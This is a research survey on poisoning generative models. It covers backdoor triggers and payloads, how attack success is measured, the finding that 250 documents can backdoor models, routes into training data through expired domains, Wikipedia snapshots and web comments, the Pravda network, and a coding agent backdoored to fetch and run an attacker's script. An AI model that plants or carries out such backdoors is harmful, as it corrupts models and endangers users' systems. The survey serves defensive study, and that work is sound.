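# Detecting and correcting data poisoning and model poisoning in generative models

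## How generative models are poisoned and how the damage is measured

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images, audio or computer code resembling their training data. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of such a model before its users receive it. An attacker either slips material into the training data or tampers with the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output. A poisoned model usually works well in ordinary use. Its fault may appear only when the input contains a certain word, topic or image feature, so ordinary quality testing tends to miss it.

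### Training stages and points of attack

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Most of the text comes from the web. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, also describes a stage between these two. After training on web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, the developers continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data before post-training.

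The training stages use very different amounts of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stage and 45 billion in post-training (less than 1% of the total). The pretraining data is too large for people to read in full. Because developers usually curate their post-training data privately, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats pretraining as the exposed stage.

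Post-training often starts with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, here a collection of example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may follow. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

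Most image generators learn from captioned pictures, again largely from the web. The common design is the diffusion model. Developers add random noise to a picture and train a network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The finished generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the user's prompt remains. Users and companies fine-tune these models too, for instance to produce a particular drawing style. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern of pretraining and fine-tuning in image, text and audio models, so attackers have much the same opportunities to poison each of them.

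The web gives attackers the most opportunity to poison training data, because anyone can publish there. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and replace its content before the next developer downloads it. Attackers could also poison fine-tuning data, which developers often gather from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker could become one of these contractors, but they add that researchers have done less work on how practical this would be.

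Dishonest raters can poison human feedback. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites work in which an attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the raters' comparisons between model outputs to corrupt models of up to 13 billion weights through a reward model. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a reward model, 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour. Attackers can also upload already poisoned weights to public hubs, where others download and adapt them. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists uploaded datasets and uploaded models as the two surfaces attackers commonly exploit.

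### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker changes only the data, and the developer's own training run then corrupts the model. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training data, measured in tokens or documents. Model poisoning means corrupting a model's weights, by malicious training or direct editing, before others use or fine-tune it. The European Union's AI Act names both attacks.

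An attacker can use the same bad examples for data poisoning or model poisoning. Posting them online for a developer to collect is data poisoning, while training a model on them and uploading the result is model poisoning. The difference is large for the victim. A developer with poisoned data still has the bad examples and can in principle find them, but someone who downloads a poisoned model gets only its weights, not the examples used to train it.

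Malware in a model file is a separate problem from poisoning. A February 2026 Microsoft post on detecting poisoned language models divides a model into its weights and the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malware in the file so that loading the model runs it, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this. Poisoned weights contain no such program, only numbers that encode bad behaviour, so a malware scan can miss them.

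Planted text can manipulate a model without poisoning it. Many applications fetch web pages or documents at run time and place them in the model's input, and an attacker who controls such a page can hide instructions in it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks that target the document database of such a system and require no training. Deleting the planted document ends the attack because the weights never changed. A retrieved page may also contain the phrase that activates behaviour already put into the weights by poisoning.

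### What attackers want

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which older papers call trojans. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic, style or image feature. The payload is the behaviour that the trigger activates. Early triggers for language models were odd strings of characters, which can look out of place in a sentence. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) traces a shift towards triggers based on meaning, which blend into normal requests.

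A trigger can be a natural feature of the input, which a filter that looks for inserted words or sounds would not find. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice activated the payload. With two minutes of real recordings plus synthetic speech, the backdoor in one model fired on 90.2% of new clips of that person and 1.7% of clips of other speakers.

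Other attackers want the model to have a false belief or bias that is always present, such as praising one company or repeating a false medical claim to everybody who asks. Any user may encounter such a change, so it is easier to find by chance, but it also looks like an ordinary error or an opinion picked up from the web.

The remaining aim is to leak private data. This may be personal information in the training data, which a poisoned model reveals more readily, or the files and messages that an agent handles for its user. The aims of poisoning overlap in practice, since an attacker can use a trigger to set off a leak, as with any other payload.

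### From image classifiers to generative models

Krčo and colleagues credit Geigel (2013) with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, a payload activated by a particular input sequence. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. They trained a traffic-sign detector on photographs, some with a small patch and a false label. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with the patch as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on untouched pictures stayed within three percentage points of a normal detector's.

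Gu and colleagues then simulated a user who downloads this network, unaware of the backdoor, and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The new network classified 74.9% of clean pictures correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the patch. Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons that responded only to the patch. When they multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on patched pictures and 68.3% on clean ones. Both kinds of model poisoning, malicious training and direct editing of weights, thus existed by 2017.

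Defences followed quickly, and Reese and colleagues single out Neural Cleanse. For each class, this method searches for a small change to the image that would make the classifier assign any input to that class. A class is suspect if an unusually small change is enough. The search works because a classifier has a short, known list of possible outputs and because pixel values vary smoothly, so an algorithm can improve its guess step by step.

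Poisoning is harder to detect in text generators because the payload may be anything from a slanted opinion to insecure code, and because tokens are discrete, unlike pixel values, which vary almost continuously. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token strings. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), an early benchmark for generative language models, covered data poisoning, weight poisoning, and attacks on a model's internal states and step-by-step reasoning. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete. That conclusion seems too sweeping for short, fixed triggers, since newer methods can recover some of them, but it still holds for triggers that consist of a topic or a situation.

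### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. In the notation of *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), slightly adapted:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that produce the payload ÷ all triggered inputs) × 100%

The number means little without two comparisons. Suppose an auditor suspects that a certain phrase makes a shopping assistant recommend one brand. The auditor writes 200 shopping questions and asks the assistant each one with and without the phrase, then asks a clean model of the same kind the versions with the phrase.

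| Model and input | Questions | Brand recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model, phrase present | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Suspect model, phrase absent | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Clean model, phrase present | 200 | 4 | 2% |

The attack success rate is 92%. The second row shows that the suspect model does not always favour the brand. The third row shows that the phrase has no such effect on a clean model. If the clean model had also reached 90%, the phrase itself would be steering the answers, and there would be no reason to suspect a backdoor.

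Poisoned models sometimes misbehave without the trigger too. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one of the roughly 800 poisoned models in their benchmark, *ToxScreen*, to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared. It complied with 79% of triggered requests, but also with 45% of requests that had no trigger, so the trigger accounts for only 34 percentage points. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned model produced the payload for 92.7% of requests with the trigger and 0.0% of ordinary test requests, and clean models never produced it.

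The 92.7% figure uses a generous count. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the payload. If each try independently had only an 8% chance of producing the payload, the success rate by this count would be 93%, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that can do lasting harm in one step, but the figure is not comparable with single-try rates from other papers.

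Souly and colleagues also test with near-triggers, strings that resemble the trigger without matching it. If these set off the payload too, the backdoor is imprecise, and a defender is more likely to find it by accident.

A bias that is always present has no untriggered condition, so the poisoned model can only be compared with a clean one. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) measures a planted preference by asking a model, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite thing of some kind and counting how often it names the target. It also asks for the least favourite, to check whether the model merely mentions the target more often in general. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares how often a planted name appears in the poisoned model's output and in that of a baseline trained the same way on clean data.

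Measuring an attack's success also requires deciding whether the payload appeared. If the payload is a class label or a fixed string, a simple comparison is enough. Deciding whether a paragraph is hostile, biased or unhelpful without good reason takes judgement, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses another language model for this because human grading is subjective and costly. Any mistakes that model makes then affect the measured attack success rate.

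A good benchmark score is no evidence against a backdoor, because the benchmark questions do not contain the trigger. Suppose a model correctly answers a share *a* of normal questions and a share *b* of triggered ones, and a share *q* of the test contains the trigger. Its score is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. When *q* is zero, the score is *a*, however low *b* is. At the largest model size, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Poisoning can have side effects, though. Hughes and colleagues saw scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, move by up to 10 points, in a direction that depended on the payload. They could detect this only because they had trained a matching clean model for comparison.

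Evaluating a detector also requires measuring its false positive rate, the share of clean models, inputs or documents it wrongly flags as poisoned. If a hub holds 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, a scanner that catches 90% of the poisoned models and flags 1% of the clean ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because a badly trained classifier that keeps making the same mistake looks much like a poisoned one.

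### What a defender has to work with

A defender with access to the training data can look for the poison itself. They can use published checksums to check whether a downloaded dataset differs from the original, filter out suspicious documents, and try to trace a bad output to the training examples that caused it. They can then delete those examples and retrain the model, or attempt unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen examples without full retraining. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. In most cases, only the developer has access to the training data.

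Access to a model's weights allows a different kind of search, and anyone can download, inspect and modify the weights of an open-weight model. TrojAI's teams mainly used two methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find inputs that activate a payload. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's contests, but it takes far more computation.

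Someone with access to the weights can also try to repair a model by training it further, removing neurons or editing the weights directly. Fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues, but some language-model backdoors have survived extensive safety training. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and note that a repaired model loses some accuracy even if it was never poisoned.

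A clean reference model, a comparable model known to be free of poison, makes almost every test easier. It supplies the third row of the table above and lets a defender compare weights directly. If the suspect model descends from it, the simplest correction is to return to the clean model and repeat the later training on trusted data. But Hughes and colleagues consider this access unrealistic for most auditors, who cannot be sure that any related model available to them is clean.

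A defender with only query access can send inputs and study the outputs, sometimes using a second language model to ask the questions. Microsoft's scanner, for example, cannot examine a model offered only as an online service. The defender also cannot correct the weights, and can only contain the damage by filtering inputs and outputs, limiting what the model may do without approval, or changing supplier.

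## 250 poisoned documents, and how they could reach a training set

A developer who controls the training data can try to remove poison before it affects any weights. How hard this is depends partly on how much poison an attacker needs. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tried, and that the percentage of poisoned training data hardly mattered. Earlier work had usually stated the amount needed as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for instance, gave their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and 0.1% of a very large dataset is more than most attackers could plant.

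### Why the count mattered and the percentage did not

The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. It trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and dataset size. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

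Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a payload of random tokens. The attack is crude, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. They could not do the same with a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because a model at that stage has not yet learned to refuse them.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. If a language model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, each calculated from the tokens before it, then

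perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text is noticeably degraded at that point.

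The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need for a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
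|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could explain why the extra clean text does not dilute the poison. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were about equally easy to poison with half or double the usual amount of clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model little about what should follow the trigger.

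The team repeated the test with a different payload. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because it has to update its weights on the poison a certain number of separate times.

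Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and mixed the poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. They fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one describes only the range they tested. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the German-switching backdoor's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

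Filtering is a weaker defense when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents still leaves 250 if the attacker planted 25,000.

### Further training and the limits of the result

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though slowly in Pythia. Several poisoned Pythia models that all started with attack success rates near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds over at least 1,700 further training steps, and Souly and colleagues could not explain the difference. In one test, the model soon stopped reacting to near-triggers during clean training but still reacted to the real trigger, which makes accidental discovery of the backdoor less likely. In Llama, with all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

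Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia close to zero. This case favours the defender, since whoever chose the examples knew the payload was German text.

The team did not put its poisoned models through realistic post-training, so the most practical question, whether the backdoors would survive it, remains open. Earlier results conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived post-training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had not planted them during pretraining.

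Scale is another limit, since the largest dataset had 260 billion tokens and Olmo 3's pretraining used about 23 times as many. The payloads were also simple, and Anthropic's summary restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues do not know whether it takes more poison to plant a more complex payload, such as the one Hu and colleagues used in pretraining to make an agent take harmful actions.

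### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents directly to their own datasets. A real attacker would first have to get them into a developer's training set, which most earlier papers assumed was possible. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways to do it.

Carlini and colleagues described one attack, split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired domain from a dataset's list of web addresses and replaces the pictures there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections of captioned images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded images from such old lists, the researchers bought some expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only error messages. They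 counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

The other method, frontrunning, needs control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order. If someone vandalises an article just before its turn, the snapshot keeps the bad version even though editors soon repair the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit records that an attacker could have changed 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot this way. Their estimates for other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing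 would reduce the figures considerably.

Both attacks have defences that take fairly little effort. To defend against split-view poisoning, the curator can publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes, and the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this after the team warned their maintainers. However, the check produces many false positives. One 2018 dataset listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, about 62% of the images still available, although the team had found no attack on that dataset. Most of these files had presumably been resized or saved again. To defend against frontrunning, Wikipedia could shuffle the order of its snapshots or delay each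 one to give editors time to catch bad edits. A delay of a day instead of five minutes would raise the share they catch from 50% to 90%.

These defences need a trusted original or a group of moderators, and most pretraining text has neither. It comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and nobody can say what the correct version of any given page would be.

### From a web comment to a training set

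Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked for a route through ordinary websites and settled on public comment sections, where anyone can add text to a page that somebody else owns. They also asked how much of that text would still be there when training begins, which earlier studies had not measured. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

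P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment captured as text) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first term they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the others they worked on stored copies, so as not to spam real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. The text extractor captured 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with a captured comment passed every filter. So

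0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 186,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.00134). This is a modest job for automated commenting software, since only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section.

A real attacker would probably have to try more pages than this estimate. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, and they pass the filters as often as the rest, the number to try rises to about 820,000. Spam protection and moderators would raise it further, but they can't be seen in a stored copy of a page. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it ignores the chance that the crawler never returns to collect the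 new comment.

A more basic problem with combining the two papers is that nobody has shown that 250 comments of 37 words would have the same effect as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and each contained several hundred tokens of gibberish.

### What the filters remove

HalfLife can also be read as a test of data curation as a poison detector. Here is what happens to a million pages if an attacker tries to leave a comment on every one:

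| Stage | What it removes | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment system present | Pages without one | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | Menus, boilerplate and some of the comments | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked addresses, unsuitable page or word lengths, too many symbols, repetition | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| English filter | Pages that are probably not in English | 40.4% | 2,840 |
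| Quality classifier | Pages that score too low for their topic | 47.1% | 1,340 |

A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. Together, the other filters discarded 94.5% of pages with a captured planted comment and 92.8% of comparable pages with their natural comments, so they barely distinguished between the two. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. Graf and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to reword planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly.

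Some developers now filter web text and then have a language model rewrite it in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on pages that had already passed the filters. They planted four kinds of poison, with at least 257 documents for each, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and poison meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Where the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70.0% of documents and the trigger in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%.

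This pattern arises because the rewriting model keeps a paragraph's meaning and replaces its wording. It usually drops random tokens, which have no meaning to keep, and odd trigger phrases, which look like mistakes. A false but fluent claim is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase repeats it. Rewriting would therefore have removed nearly all the poison that Souly and colleagues used, without anyone detecting it, but it offers far less protection against planted opinions or false medical claims. The harmful answers that lost their triggers are a different problem, because the model now trains on them as ordinary text.

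Advertising fails as a route at the capture stage, although it looks even easier than comments because anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, and ad networks need those scripts to fill their slots when a visitor opens the page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad units on 330,567 archived pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most slots filled, but 75.9% of the units were separate frames whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser, so the estimate for this route is zero.

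Some better filters would target comments. Developers could strip out comments before training or judge them separately from the article. They could also treat pages that take anonymous posts as riskier, and compare successive crawls of a page to see what visitors have added. Graf and colleagues propose all of these but test none. The blogging system WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there would also prevent much of the poisoning through comments. Stripping comments seems the surest measure, though it would also remove a great deal of genuine human conversation from the training data.

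### How much of the poison trained models kept

To see whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on Dolma 3 web text mixed with planted claims. The claims favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a sentence and to the same sentence with the names swapped. The clean pretrained models scored between 52% and 55%, where 50% means no preference.

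The next table shows the effect of poisoning 0.1% of tokens, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size. The instruction tuning used unpoisoned chat and safety examples.

| Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
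| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Larger models absorbed the bias just as well in pretraining but kept much less of it afterwards. Each comparison used only 20 held-out sentence pairs per pair of rivals, so an effect of one to three points could easily be noise. The style of the poison also mattered. Claims written as a labelled question and answer still moved the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2.2 points, while the same claims without labels had no effect (−0.3 points).

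This is encouraging, because ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the poison's effect and nobody had to know what the poison was. But it is too early to rely on instruction tuning for this. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and Hubinger and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size for backdoors planted after pretraining. A general preference may also be easier to remove than a backdoor, because instruction tuning covers many questions about products and opinions but almost never includes the trigger.

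The experiment also gives a better estimate of how many comments an attacker would need. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poison rate in the study, 0.001%, is 520,000 tokens. That rate shifted the pretrained model by 11.2 points and the tuned one by 2.3. If a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, the attacker needs some 10,000 comments in the final dataset. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, this means trying to comment on nearly 8 million pages instead of 186,000. A state could manage that, but a casual attacker probably could not.

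### The Pravda network

At least one real campaign, the Pravda network, works on roughly this scale, with about 150 websites. The sites publish no original material and instead republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a practice it called LLM grooming.

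Such a network could poison a chatbot's training data. Or the chatbot could merely retrieve the network's pages through a web search, which the operator can stop by blocking the sites. People often confuse the two in public debate.

The argument began with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time, and that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not released its full list of questions, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers as repeating a false claim even when they mentioned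 it to debunk it.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on four chatbots in April 2025, asking 13 questions repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, so a search returns whatever exists. They acknowledge that the test was small.

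Data voids are a convincing explanation for the citations. But a citation shows only that the chatbot fetched a page. It is not evidence about the weights, so the study is much weaker evidence against the training route than its title suggests. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the largest audit so far, has the same limitation. It covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, but in only 9.8% of their English answers and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, far behind openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose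 their sources.

The evidence for the training route comes from web crawls. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Pravda content may also reach training sets indirectly through Wikipedia, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites.

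The filter results above show that a page in Common Crawl may not reach a training set. To look for traces in a model, DFRLab gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model without post-training, and checked whether it continued them word for word. The model reproduced almost exactly an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. For several websites in a pro-Chinese network, the crawler had saved only empty pages, because their articles load through scripts, as advertisements do. DFRLab could not test for Pravda's articles this way because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

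DFRLab nevertheless concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised" and cites the figure of 250 documents. The RT result supports that statement for Russian state media, but nothing yet supports it for Pravda. The figure also does not apply well to Pravda, because it is for a trigger that appears nowhere else in the data, whereas Pravda's claims about Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other writing on the same subject. DFRLab adds that only full retraining can repair a poisoned model, but the clean-training results of Souly and colleagues contradict this, at least for simple backdoors.

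There is better evidence for the general claim that state propaganda can influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that government control of the media already affects model output in this way. They first looked for state-coordinated media in open training datasets, then ran pretraining experiments, audited commercial models and compared countries. Governments that control the media have shaped much of the text available in their languages on some subjects, which puts them in a far stronger position than someone running 150 copycat sites that compete with many other sources.

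On present evidence, Pravda reaches chatbots mainly through retrieval, and not very often. It is unknown whether it has also changed any model's weights. Researchers could test this by repeating the completion test on a large base model trained on web data from 2025 or later. A negative result would not rule it out, because a model can learn a claim without memorising the article it came from. The question is easier to answer when developers publish their training data, because anyone can then search it for the network's pages.

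## A coding agent backdoored through its training data

The poisoned models described so far produced only text, such as gibberish, German answers or a preference for one car maker. A coding agent pairs a language model with a program that runs the commands the model writes, so it can also edit files, install software and run tests on the user's computer. If an attacker plants a harmful command in the model, the agent may run it with all the access the user gave it.

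Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant such a command by poisoning only the pretraining text, and whether it would survive clean post-training. Their command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the harm can change without any change to the model.

### The backdoor after clean post-training

The team trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison (about 500,000 short documents). The main trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. The team also tried a string of unusual characters as a trigger.

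Post-training had three steps, all on clean data. Fine-tuning on about 150,000 example answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands, taught the models to follow requests and use a terminal. Direct preference optimisation on 9,369 pairs of answers then trained them to prefer the safer answer in each pair. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

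None of these steps removed the backdoor, and fine-tuning strengthened it. In the largest model, the attack success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, because a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned the format of agent conversations. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. The table gives the final results, averaged over three training runs.

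| Model size (weights) | Company name, at least one hit in 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Company name, single attempt | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model's single-attempt success rate is 50.9%, much higher than the uniform 8% chance per attempt that would be enough to produce its headline rate of 92.7%. But with the rare string, a single attempt succeeds only 1.8% of the time.

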